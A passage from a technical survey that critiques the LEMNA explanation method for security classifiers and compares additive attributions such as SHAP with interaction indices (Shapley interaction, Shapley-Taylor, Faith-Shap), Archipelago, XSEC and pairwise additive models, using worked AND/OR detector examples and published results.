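4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the components stop changing.

LEMNA then picks the component that best approximates the detector near the original input and ranks the features by that component's coefficients. The analyst sees a short list of top features, as with LIME, but not the other $K-1$ components.

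### The original tests

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA in 2018 on their PDF malware detector and on four function-start detectors, one for each compiler optimisation level from O0 to O3. They used 500 masks per input and six components, and set $S$ to 0.0001 for the byte sequences and 10,000 for the PDF files because they considered PDF features relatively independent. They compared LEMNA with LIME, which also used 500 masks, and with picking features at random. They mention SHAP only in a footnote, where they describe it as very slow and worse than LIME for these applications but give no figures.

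Their first measure was approximation error, the root mean square difference between the detector's output and the surrogate's prediction over the test inputs.

| Detector | LIME's error | LEMNA's error | LIME's error divided by LEMNA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 | 17.5 |
| Function starts, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 | 7.8 |
| Function starts, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 | 13.5 |
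| Function starts, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 | 15.9 |
| PDF malware | 0.1178 | 0.0264 | 4.5 |

They describe LEMNA's error as an order of magnitude smaller for both applications, which is about right for function starts but overstates the difference for PDF files.

They also ran three tests on the selected features. In each test, they built a new input and checked whether the detector still gave it the original label.

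- **Deduction** removes the selected features from the input. If they were important, the label should change.
- **Augmentation** copies the selected features into a random input of the opposite class, which should then get the original input's label.
- **The synthetic test** keeps the selected features and gives all the others random values. The label should stay the same.

LEMNA beat LIME and random selection on all three tests. Removing its top five bytes out of 200 left at most 25% of function starts with their original label. Copying its top five PDF features into a file of the opposite class flipped the label in 75% of cases. In the synthetic test, five features were enough to keep the label 85% to 90% of the time. LIME did no better than random selection on PDF files, which Guo and colleagues attribute to sparse features that make the boundary less smooth.

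These are large differences, but the experiments do not show what caused them. Guo and colleagues found that the results on the O0 detector hardly changed with four components instead of six, or with $S$ ten times larger. They report no run with a single component, and no run on byte sequences without the fused lasso. LEMNA's advantage could therefore come from the mixture, from the fused lasso or from some other difference between the two programs.

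### Analysis: the surrogate is still additive

The formulas are enough to check whether LEMNA can represent an interaction. The conclusions here come from working through them, not from a published experiment.

Start with the mixture. Its weights $\pi_k$ are constants, so they are the same for every mask. The mixture's average prediction for a mask $x$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \beta_k x = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \beta_k\Big)\, x$$

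LEMNA's approximation is a single linear function, however many components it has, because its coefficients are averages of the components' coefficients. It could produce a curve or a corner only if the weights in those averages depended on the input, so that different components had the most weight as features were removed. Models with such weights are called "mixtures of experts". Guo and colleagues cite a classic paper on them, but the weights in LEMNA's formula do not depend on the input.

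The LEMNA paper illustrates the idea with a drawing of a curved boundary approximated by several straight segments. This approximation requires knowing where each segment begins and ends. During fitting, LEMNA uses the detector's outputs to assign masks to components. For a new mask, the fitted model gives $K$ predictions, and choosing between them requires querying the detector, which makes the prediction unnecessary.

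Guo and colleagues also write that a mixture can approximate a linear or nonlinear boundary almost perfectly given enough data, and cite a 2005 handbook chapter. *Explaining Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper on image classifiers, cites the same chapter for a different claim, that such mixtures can approximate any probability density. A density describes how often each output occurs. The AND detector for phone apps outputs 1 on a quarter of the masks and 0 on the rest. A density can match those proportions exactly without showing which masks produce a 1.

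The selected component does not capture feature interactions either, because it is also linear. The second difference of $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ is $(\beta_1+\beta_2) - \beta_1 - \beta_2 + 0 = 0$ for any coefficients.

The fused lasso can make two neighbouring coefficients equal, which gives the surrogate a term such as $b(x_2 + x_3)$. Guo and colleagues present this as modelling features in groups, but each feature still adds $b$ regardless of the other. An interaction needs a term such as $b\,x_2x_3$, which adds $b$ only if both features are present, and no value of $S$ produces one.

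The LEMNA paper gives the example of a product review in which LIME might pick out the word "not", whereas LEMNA highlights the phrase "not worth the price". With equal coefficients on the four words, deleting "not" removes only a quarter of the phrase's effect in the surrogate, but in English it turns a complaint into praise.

The constraint also depends on the order of the features. This order is meaningful for bytes and words, but arbitrary for the columns in a table of app permissions or network statistics. Even in a byte sequence, the constraint can give two distant bytes equal coefficients only if it gives every byte between them the same coefficient.

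Finally, the fused lasso constraint has practically no effect in the PDF experiment. The 135 features give 134 differences between neighbouring coefficients. If every coefficient lies between −1 and 1, which is already a generous range for an output between 0 and 1, the absolute differences add up to at most 268, far below the limit of 10,000. So on PDF files, LEMNA is in practice a plain mixture of regressions, and its results there don't test the fused lasso.

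For function starts, by contrast, $S$ is 0.0001, so no two of the 200 coefficients in a component can differ by more than 0.0001, because $S$ limits the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring coefficients. Byte values go up to 255, so for any one byte, the gap between the largest and smallest coefficients changes the predicted probability by less than 0.03. If the software applies the constraint as written, the ranking of the bytes depends on differences this small.

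### LEMNA on the AND and OR detectors

Suppose LEMNA uses two components and all four masks to explain an app that has both permissions. The components have no intercept, as in the published formula. The fit is perfect if, for each mask, at least one component matches the detector.

LEMNA can fit AND perfectly with two linear components. The first has coefficients (1, 0) for reading texts and sending data. It is correct except when the app only reads texts, where it predicts 1 and the detector outputs 0. The second has coefficients (0, 0) and is correct in that case. LEMNA uses the component that is correct for the original app, which is the first, so reading texts gets a score of 1 and sending data gets 0.

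Another perfect fit pairs (0, 0) with (1/2, 1/2). The selected component only has to be right for the original app, so any other two scores that add up to 1, even 3 and −2, would fit just as well as (1/2, 1/2). The data therefore can't be used to choose between these explanations.

If the fused lasso's $S$ is close to zero, the two coefficients have to be nearly equal, which leaves only (1/2, 1/2). But LEMNA also gives these coefficients for OR.

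| Permissions kept | AND | Selected: (1/2, 1/2) | Other: (0, 0) | OR | Selected: (1/2, 1/2) | Other: (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads texts | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sends data | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The averaging detector needs only the component (1/2, 1/2), so LEMNA gives all three detectors the same explanation, as SHAP does. The detectors differ in the component that LEMNA discards, which is (0, 0) for AND, where one permission alone does nothing, and (1, 1) for OR, where either one alone is enough. An analyst who saw both components and knew which masks belonged to each could work out the interaction.

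This assumes that the "best" component is the one right for the original input, as in Guo and colleagues' drawing. They give no formula for choosing it. If LEMNA instead kept the component that fits the most masks, the scores would be 0 and 0 for AND and 1 and 1 for OR. AND and OR would get different scores, but an analyst reading the AND scores would conclude that neither permission mattered.

### What a low approximation error proves

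The published error compares the surrogate with the detector only on the input being explained. In the AND example, the scores (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (3, −2) all give zero error on that input. KernelSHAP would also have zero error, because it forces the surrogate to match the detector on the unmasked input. A low error is therefore compatible with almost any ranking of the features.

LIME's higher errors, 0.12 to 0.18, could come from strong interactions near the inputs or from LIME's settings. In the example of five required features, an ordinary linear fit predicted 0.19 for an input on which the detector outputs 1. A fairer comparison would draw new masks after the fit and measure how well each surrogate predicts the detector's output on them. Guo and colleagues do not report such a test.

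A mixture also has many parameters relative to the data it is fitted to. The LEMNA paper gives the number as $K(2+M)$ for $K$ components and $M$ features, which is 822 for six components and 135 PDF features. LEMNA fits these parameters to 500 masks, or about 83 per component if the masks divide evenly. For a file with more than 83 nonzero features and no effective constraint on the coefficients, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit those masks exactly.

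The deduction, augmentation and synthetic tests are better evidence because they query the detector on changed inputs. They show that LEMNA finds features that matter, but they cannot show that it explains how those features combine, since all three tests change or keep the selected features as a block. An explanation that lists both permissions passes all three tests whether the detector combines them with AND or OR.

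A list with only one of the two permissions gives different results for an AND rule and an OR rule. Removing that permission from an app that has both stops the AND rule from firing but not the OR rule, while adding it to an app that has neither triggers only the OR rule. Running these kinds of query on parts of the list could therefore reveal interactions, but Guo and colleagues used them only to evaluate complete lists.

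### What LEMNA gains

Grouping neighbours is useful in itself, because an analyst reading machine code wants to see whole instructions, and scattered single bytes are hard to read. In one example, the function-start detector correctly flags the byte 31, and LEMNA highlights the next two bytes, ed 5e. The byte 31 often occurs in the middle of functions, but 31 ed 5e opens a standard startup routine called `_start`. Someone who knows machine code will recognise that sequence at once.

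That person also has to supply the interaction. In another example, LEMNA gives a high score to the byte 04, which is part of an instruction that fetches a function's first argument. Guo and colleagues explain that with a different value in that position, the instruction would not necessarily indicate a function start. Their explanation is about bytes in combination, and it comes from their knowledge of compilers. The score for 04 would look the same if the byte were evidence by itself.

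A mixture can also give a better local slope than one regression. If each component had its own intercept, which the published formula does not include, one component could be $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. This matches AND on the original app and on both masks with one permission removed, and its scores of 1 and 1 are the true effects of removing each permission. For OR, a component that always predicts 1 matches the same three masks and gives scores of 0 and 0. An evenly weighted linear regression gives each permission 1/2 in both cases because it is also fitted to the empty mask. However, the mixture only recovers the occlusion scores, which can be computed directly with one query per feature.

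The companion paper gives some evidence that mixtures select better features. Guo, Huang and colleagues used a mixture with a different penalty to explain image classifiers, kept only the most important segments of each image and blanked the rest. On ImageNet photographs, the classifier recognised 85.6% of the images from the mixture's top ten segments, compared with 66.05% from LIME's and 14.2% from SHAP's. On handwritten digits, the figures were 100% for the mixture and 99.95% for LIME. They assume that one component of the mixture is enough near any given input, but concede that this sometimes fails. They propose combining the coefficients of several components linearly when it does, which gives another linear function.

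An explanation that picks out better features can be enough to repair a detector. Guo and colleagues retrained their detectors on new samples, which they made by taking each misclassified input and giving its five most misleading features random values. On the O2 function-start detector, missed starts fell from 107 to 59 and false alarms from 129 to 62. On PDF files, missed malware fell from 28 to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. They seem to have counted errors on the same test data they took the misclassified inputs from, so the improvement on new files is probably smaller. They also report no comparison with samples built from LIME's features or from random ones.

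### Replications and later use

Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA with three components and 500 masks, and ranked it below LIME overall. For one malicious Android app, LEMNA marked 2,048 instructions as clearly relevant, while a method that traces the output back through the network's layers marked 14. They attributed a similar excess on another detector to the fused lasso. This fits the formulas, because the fused lasso spreads scores across neighbouring features and LEMNA has no second penalty to reduce unimportant scores to zero.

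The PDF results in the LEMNA paper may not come from the procedure it describes, which is another problem for anyone trying to reproduce them. The released code, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, uses LEMNA only for function starts. For the PDF detector it has a separate mixture model, fitted to a set of real files rather than to masked copies of one file. The paper's PDF examples look more like the output of that second model. All four explanations list the same five features, and in each of them some of the five have the value 0. A mask that sets features to 0 cannot change a feature that is already 0, so masking one file could not have shown that such a feature mattered.

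Researchers still use LEMNA as a baseline. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own detector, XSEC, which produces an explanation along with each prediction. They reused the deduction, augmentation and synthetic tests. LEMNA concentrated its scores on very few features, and did so more than any other method on PDF files and phishing websites, but they found its fidelity generally lower than XSEC's. They had an interest in that result, and they do not list LEMNA among the methods that XSEC consistently beat. Plain occlusion did best on the deduction test, so a method can evidently do well on it without accounting for interactions.

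Shreekumar and colleagues also ran each method twice with different random seeds and compared the top ten features. On PDF files, LEMNA's two lists shared 38% of their features and LIME's shared 12%. Warnecke and colleagues had found 30% for LEMNA and 45% for LIME on the same kind of file. The two studies differ on which method is more stable, but in both, most of LEMNA's top ten features changed between runs. LEMNA also took 2,297 seconds to explain the PDF test set, compared with 194 for LIME, and could not handle detectors with more than two classes.

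Later sources still repeat the original description of LEMNA. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as designed to handle feature dependency and nonlinear local boundaries. *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* (2025) counts it among the methods that replaced LIME's linear surrogate with one that can capture complex boundaries, and proposes regression splines for the same purpose. Unlike LEMNA, splines divide the feature space into regions and fit a separate piece in each, so the input determines which piece applies. If the spline model can also multiply terms for different features, it can contain $x_1x_2$, which is exactly the AND detector.

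## The case for measuring interactions directly

A surrogate with a term for $x_1x_2$ has a coefficient on that term, and an analyst can read it. Researchers who want to measure interactions directly argue that an explanation should report such coefficients next to the single-feature scores:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

For an app with both permissions, SHAP gives the AND, OR and averaging detectors the same scores. In this longer formula, the interaction term $\phi_{12}$ is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. An operator who wrote a blocking rule from the AND explanation would then know to block only apps with both permissions.

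In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain a version of the language model BERT that predicts whether a film review is positive. In a review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each have a negative score, but the interaction term for the pair is +0.818. A list of single-word scores has no separate entry for the pair.

### Three ways to average a second difference

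With more than two features, the second difference of a pair can change with the other features that are present. If $T$ is a set of other features, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

The three best-known indices all average this quantity over the possible sets $T$, but with different weights.

The Shapley interaction index glues the two features together and puts the glued pair in a random order with all the other features. $T$ is whatever comes before the pair, so every size of $T$ counts equally:

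$$\sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, leave the two features separate in the random order and let $T$ be the features that come before both. This gives more weight to small sets:

$$\frac{2}{d}\sum_{T} \frac{1}{\binom{d-1}{|T|}}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

Their term for a single feature is simply the effect of adding it to the empty mask.

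Faith-Shap is a regression that uses KernelSHAP's weights, including the infinite weights on the empty and full masks, but adds a column for every pair of features. Its pair terms are also averages of second differences, with the most weight on medium-sized sets.

All three indices keep some properties of Shapley values. If a detector is the sum of two others, its terms are the sums of theirs. Interchangeable features get equal terms, and a feature that does not affect the output gets no interactions. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also keep local accuracy, meaning their single-feature and pair terms add up to the change in output. The Shapley interaction index does not, because it uses the Shapley values as its single-feature terms, and those already add up to the whole change. It keeps a recursive property instead. The term for a pair is the Shapley value of one feature when the other is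 always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent.

With only two features, $T$ has to be empty, so the three indices agree on the pair.

| | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair term, all three indices | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Each feature, Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each feature, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sum of all terms, Shapley interaction index | 2 | 0 | 1 |
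| Sum of all terms, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They can differ with three features. The port-scan detector used three signs, and SHAP gave each a score of 1/3 whether the detector required all three, any two or just one. The formulas give the following terms for those three versions and for a detector that averages the signs.

| | All three | Any two | Any one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
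| Shapley interaction index, each pair | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, each pair | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, each sign | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, each pair | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, each sign | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 |

Each index distinguishes some detectors that SHAP cannot, but none distinguishes all four. Shapley-Taylor gives identical explanations for "all three" and "any two", although an attacker has to hide one sign to evade the first and two to evade the second. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap give identical explanations for "any two" and the average. In the "any two" detector, a pair has a second difference of 1 if the third sign is absent and −1 if it is present, and these cancel. Pair terms can therefore miss interactions among three signs, just as SHAP misses interactions between two. Adding a term for the triple would distinguish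 all four detectors.

### Getting the terms out of a detector

Many malware detectors are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. SHAP interaction values are exact for such models, according to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026). TreeSHAP, the algorithm that computes them, uses the recursive property. It calculates every feature's Shapley value with feature $j$ always present, then with $j$ always absent, and takes the difference. Each leaf of a tree depends only on the features tested on the way to it, so the algorithm does not have to go through $2^d$ masks. But it needs access to the trees, so it cannot explain a detector that an organisation can only query. The shap software splits each pair term equally between two cells of a table, so the AND pair appears as 1/2 in each.

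Archipelago, the method of Tsang and colleagues, needs only queries. It has two parts, a detector of interactions and a way of scoring them.

1. For each pair, calculate the second difference with all other features as they are in the input, and again with all other features at their baselines.
2. Square the two results and average them. A large value means that the pair interacts.
3. Merge overlapping pairs into groups, so that every feature belongs to exactly one group.
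4. Score each group by setting all other features to their baselines and recording how far the output is from the all-baseline output.

Tsang and colleagues score whole groups because they think a second difference is a good test for an interaction but a poor measure of its effect. In their example, a negative review contains "bad" and "awful". The second word adds little negative sentiment to the first, so the second difference is positive, and a method that reports this difference gives two negative words a positive score. Archipelago would give the group a negative score.

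Squaring makes sense for sentiment, but for the phone apps it removes the sign, which the analyst needs. Archipelago therefore gives the same result for AND and OR, one group with a score of 1. It does distinguish both from the averaging detector, where it finds two separate features with scores of 1/2. To learn which kind of interaction is present, an analyst has to look at the unsquared second differences.

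*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that Integrated Hessians is a continuous counterpart of Shapley-Taylor. It adds up the model's mixed second derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input. These derivatives measure how much the slope in one feature changes as another feature changes, and computing them requires access to the model's internals. Tsang and colleagues point out that the method does not apply to ReLU functions. These consist of straight pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even if the features interact. Anyone with a ReLU network has to replace its activation function with a smooth one before using the method.

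*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki et al., 2024) collects many of these algorithms in one Python package. For tree ensembles, it includes TreeSHAP-IQ, which uses the trees' structure to extend TreeSHAP to groups of any size. For other models, it has estimators that only query the model. One is the sampling algorithm from *SHAP-IQ* (2023), which uses each query to update the estimates for all groups at once, so thousands of pairs do not each need their own queries. Each estimate is noisy, though, if the total number of queries is small.

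Muschalik and colleagues tested the estimators on 100 benchmark problems, and none was best on all of them. Methods that use a KernelSHAP-style regression explained individual predictions best, but they were less accurate when large groups of features interacted. Adding pair terms to SHAP's single-feature scores made the explanations match the models much better on masked inputs.

How much pair terms can help depends on the number of features in the combination. For a detector that needs $k$ features at once, adding all the pairs to a linear surrogate raises its $R^2$ from $k/(2^k-1)$ to $\big(k + \binom{k}{2}\big)/(2^k-1)$ on masks that keep each feature independently with probability $1/2$.

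| Features required ($k$) | $R^2$, single terms | $R^2$, single and pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

### What all the pairs cost

The 135 PDF features form 135 × 134 / 2 = 9,045 pairs. EMBER-2018, a public collection of Windows program files, describes each file with 2,381 features, which form 2,833,390 pairs.

A pairwise surrogate for the PDF detector has 9,181 unknowns: a constant, 135 single terms and 9,045 pair terms. Security studies such as those by Guo and colleagues and by Warnecke and colleagues used 500 masks per input, and infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit those 500 outputs perfectly. With 500 masks, a full pairwise surrogate can be determined for at most 31 features. A Lasso penalty will still return a single answer, but that answer is good only if few pairs matter.

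Even small problems need more than 500 queries. Tsai and colleagues explained film reviews of 15 words, which have 105 pairs, and counted the queries each index needed to bring its average squared error below 0.001. Faith-Shap needed about 890, Shapley-Taylor 2,780 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. On a table of bank customers with 17 features, the numbers were about 890, 7,370 and 10,420. Faith-Shap used a penalised regression here and the other two used random orderings, so the comparison is partly between estimators.

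Measuring second differences directly avoids the regression. With all other features kept as they are, it takes one query for the input, 135 for the single removals and 9,045 for the pairs, or 9,181 in total. Archipelago also measures them around the baseline, which doubles the total to 18,362. At a thousand queries per second, the 9,181 queries take nine seconds. The same calculation for a program file with 2,381 features takes 47 minutes, which is far too long for one alert out of hundreds.

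Many inputs need fewer queries than this. If the baseline is 0, pairs that include a feature at 0 need no queries, so a PDF file with 40 nonzero features has only 780 pairs to measure. Other methods, such as SPEX and ProxySPEX for language models, look for a small number of strong interactions without trying every pair.

### A check with 56 queries

An analyst who already has SHAP or LIME scores can test the ten features with the largest scores for interactions. This takes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 queries to the detector: one on the original input, one with each feature removed, and one with each pair removed. For each pair, the analyst calculates the second difference, which is the original output minus the two outputs with one feature removed, plus the output with both removed. A positive second difference points to an AND-like pair, and a negative one usually points to an OR-like pair. Dhamdhere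 and colleagues take a similar shortcut on long texts by picking a few influential words with an attribution method and calculating Shapley-Taylor terms only for those.

The measured interaction depends on which output goes into the calculation. Suppose a detector adds up evidence and converts the total to a probability with the S-shaped logistic function. The total is −2 with neither feature, 2 with either one and 6 with both, so each feature adds 4 and the two don't interact. But the probabilities are 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998, and their second difference is −0.64. The features look redundant only because the probability cannot go above 1. Tsang and colleagues avoid this by using the total before the conversion, and analysts should do the same if they have access to it.

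The check can only find pairs within the top ten, so it misses features that interact strongly but have scores near zero. Under XOR, for example, both permissions have a Shapley value of 0. Occlusion would list them, but it gives zeros under OR, where SHAP does not. Taking five features from a SHAP list and five from an occlusion list would catch both cases with the same 56 queries.

Testing pairs can also miss three redundant features, even if all of them are in the top ten. Suppose that any one of the three port-scan signs is enough for an alert. The detector still outputs 1 when any one or two signs are removed, so every second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The analyst would conclude that the signs do not interact and that none of them matters. Removing every set of three as well would reveal the redundancy, but would take 120 more queries.

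A fix that needs fewer queries is to measure from the baseline as well, which is Archipelago's second context. Adding one sign to an empty input changes the output from 0 to 1, and adding another changes nothing, so the second difference is −1. This doubles the number of queries to 112. But a detector that fires on any three of five signs still has a second difference of zero in both contexts, because two signs are too few to trigger it and removing two leaves enough. Tsang and colleagues leave out mixed contexts because they think interactions are unlikely to depend on a particular mixture of input and baseline values. That assumption seems more plausible for words than for detectors that count warning signs.

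With 1,024 queries, the analyst can try every combination of the ten features. This gives the exact values of all three indices for those ten, with the other features left unchanged.

Measuring interactions directly does not make the masks more realistic. Mohseni and colleagues prove that if groups of file features depend on each other, filling in some groups from another file produces combinations whose distribution differs from that of real files. Their proof concerns SHAP, but a second difference needs the same kinds of masks. If a mask removes the imported functions but leaves the file size and section layout unchanged, the result reflects how the detector responds to a file that no compiler would produce.

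### XSEC learns groups and reports single scores

XSEC, a detector by Shreekumar and colleagues, learns groups of features during training, so there is no need to search for them when producing an explanation. In their example, a phishing page's links and images are suspicious together but not separately.

For each class, such as "malicious", XSEC learns ten masks and ten prototypes. A mask selects a small set of features. The network multiplies the input by the mask, encodes the result as a point, and measures how close this point is to the mask's prototype, a typical point for the class. The last layer adds the similarities with fixed weights to get a total for each class. During training, penalties push the mask values towards 0 or 1, keep the masks small, and make them differ. After training, the masks are the same for every input.

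To explain a decision, XSEC takes the predicted class's most similar prototypes, three in most of the tests, and adds up their masks weighted by similarity:

$$w = \sum_{j} s_j\, m_j$$

The result is one score per feature, with no record of which features were grouped together. Suppose one mask selects links and images, another selects URL length and domain age, and both have a similarity of 3. All four features get a score of 3. They would get the same scores if the masks had paired links with URL length and images with domain age.

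This is a choice about presentation, since XSEC could show analysts the masks, which contain information about interactions. Because the last layer only adds, two features that never share a mask cannot interact in the total for a class, provided the masks are exactly 0 where they should be. Two features that share a mask may still not interact, because the encoder could treat them separately, but analysts would have far fewer pairs to check.

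As an attribution method, XSEC had the best fidelity in the synthetic test on PDF files and on both network datasets. Shreekumar and colleagues report that it consistently beat LIME and SHAP. It was also much more stable and faster.

| | XSEC | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten features shared by two runs, PDF files | 100% | 12% | 17% | 38% |
| Same, phishing websites | 100% | 56% | 77% | 70% |
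| Same, network intrusion | 100% | 42% | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds to explain the test set, PDF files | 3.4 | 194 | 402 | 2,297 |
| Same, phishing websites | 1.4 | 18 | 43 | 517 |
| Same, network intrusion | 4.6 | 40 | 294 | 1,061 |

XSEC scored 100% on stability because it uses no random numbers once it is trained. Occlusion also scored 100%. The test did not cover retraining, which could produce different masks.

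XSEC can explain only its own decisions, so an organisation would have to replace its existing detector and lose some accuracy. XSEC got 1.05% wrong on PDF files and 6.15% wrong on phishing websites, compared with 0.15% and 3.90% for an ordinary neural network. As with LEMNA, the fidelity tests do not measure whether learning groups of features helps anyone understand combinations. The published case study also examines a single feature, the minimum "time to live" of a connection's packets, which is 31 for most harmless traffic in that dataset.

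### Pairwise additive models

Instead of estimating pair terms for a finished detector, one can train a detector that consists of them. A pairwise additive model adds up curves for single features and surfaces for selected pairs:

$$\beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

The total is usually on a log-odds scale, and a fixed function turns it into a probability. The explanation is the model itself, so it has no fidelity problem. An analyst can view each surface as a heatmap, and the AND detector's would be a two-by-two grid with one bright cell.

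The most common version is the Explainable Boosting Machine. According to *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), a study of satellite images, the model first fits the single-feature curves, a little at a time and in rotation. It then ranks pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining errors, and uses cross-validation to decide how many to keep. It does not add larger groups automatically, so it would have trouble with a rule that needs five features at once. The analyst gets a short list of pairs, selected using the training data rather than the individual alert.

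*BAM* (2026) restricts each feature pair to a simple formula, which people can read more easily than a free-form surface. With the right pairs, the model can match the accuracy of additive models that have no pairs and come close to that of less restricted pairwise models. An example model in the paper predicts survival on the Titanic with three pair functions and a constant.

Security researchers have tried such models. El-Mihoub, Nolle and Stahl (2022), in *Explainable Boosting Machines for Network Intrusion Detection with Features Reduction*, compared them favourably with other classifiers. *Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems* (2024) proposes additive models, including a version with pair terms, for security data that arrive continuously. In the related field of card fraud, *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an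 Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) ranks single features and pairs in one list.

For malware, Anthony, Galadima and colleagues (2025) come closest to achieving what this approach is meant to do, in *Rule Extraction and Interaction-Aware Explainability for AI-Driven Malware Detection*. They trained a neural network on EMBER features converted to 0 or 1 and explained it at three levels. SHAP scores rank the single features, interaction terms show which pairs strengthen or weaken each other, and an extended version of the Anchors algorithm extracts rules that combine several features. An operator can directly use a rule of the form "if A and B, then malicious". But Anthony and colleagues present the interactions as deeper insight into the detector rather than as a correction of errors in the SHAP scores.

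El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured interactions in their 2026 audit of network detectors, but published cases in which a pair term overturned a conclusion about a malware or intrusion detector are hard to find. The argument for using pair terms in security therefore rests mainly on the mathematics and on results from text and general tabular data.

### Conflicting indices and unreadable lists

The indices can even give the same interaction opposite signs. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a project. A group earns one unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in it, except that a person working alone earns nothing. Without the exception, every index would give each pair −0.1. With the exception, which affects only 11 of the 2,048 possible groups, Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1.

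Tsai and colleagues chose this example to favour their own index, as Dhamdhere and colleagues had done with the majority function, which fires if at least half the features are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 for that function, and Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this cannot be right because the function depends on combinations of features. Faith-Shap also gives every pair 0 when there are three features, which makes the function the same as the "any two" port-scan detector.

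If no interaction involves more than two features, all three indices give the same pair terms, so they can differ only in how they divide larger interactions among pairs. This makes comparing them useful, because a difference between two indices shows that pairs are not enough to describe the detector. Someone who has queried all 1,024 combinations of ten features can calculate both indices from the same results.

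*How do features act in an individual prediction?* raises a different objection. A negative pair term can mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. Suppose a detector flags apps that read text messages unless a known publisher signed them. The second difference of the two features is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as for OR, where the features are substitutes. The single terms distinguish the two cases in this example. Under Shapley-Taylor, they are 1 for reading text messages and 0 for the signature, but 1 and 1 for OR. An analyst who sees only a ranked list of pairs could easily guess wrong, and with many overlapping pairs the single terms may not help.

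Nobody can look through 9,045 pair terms for one alert, and showing only the largest could mislead. If sampling gives each term a random error of about 0.01, the largest of the 9,045 terms would be around 0.04 even in a detector with no interactions. A list of the top ten pairs would then look meaningful but consist entirely of noise. Exact methods such as TreeSHAP avoid this problem, as do direct second differences of a detector that always gives the same output for the same input.

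Other measures of interaction keep appearing. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) scores all pairs by removing features jointly, and names SHAP interaction values as the natural benchmark for future comparison. Muschalik and colleagues' package already offers more than a dozen indices. They warn that users can misread interactions if they choose the wrong index, and that showing too many can cause information overload. They suggest that wider adoption may require testing the explanations on people.

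## The case for keeping additive scores and computing them better

An analyst can read ten scores for every alert, but not thousands of pair terms. Defenders of additive explanations accept that such scores hide how features combine, but argue that most bad explanations have other causes, such as too few masks, unrealistic masks or poor settings. They argue that fixing those would help analysts more than adding pair terms.

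### What analysts can do with a list

Analysts often know which features ought to matter, and they can compare a short list with that knowledge directly. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) asked analysts at the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia which features determine whether a network alert is important. The analysts named five, including how often the rule behind the alert fires per day. The researchers then built a neural network from 20,000 labelled groups of alerts, and its feature scores agreed strongly with the analysts' five. But the researchers had asked for features, not combinations, so the agreement does not show that a list is all an analyst needs.

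Scores for single features can also expose a weak detector. When Warnecke and colleagues explained a PDF malware detector, two counts of JavaScript elements dominated the scores. JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the benign ones, so an attacker could perhaps evade the detector by leaving it out or disguising it. In an Android detector, a touchscreen requirement, a launcher entry and the internet permission marked apps as benign. The scores identified these features individually, and the researchers inferred that the three "together form an artifact" of the training data.

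Another advantage of Shapley values over pair terms is that the Shapley axioms allow only one set of scores once the baseline is fixed. Analysts who use pair terms have to choose between indices that can disagree even about an interaction's sign.

If a model is additive, SHAP loses nothing. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove this for models that add up one curve per feature, whatever the shape of the curves. The proof holds even for correlated features, provided that SHAP fills in absent features independently of the present ones, as KernelSHAP does. They also trained such a model on census data, and the KernelSHAP scores for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve. But a user can't tell from the scores alone whether a model is additive, and so needs other evidence that the scores are enough.

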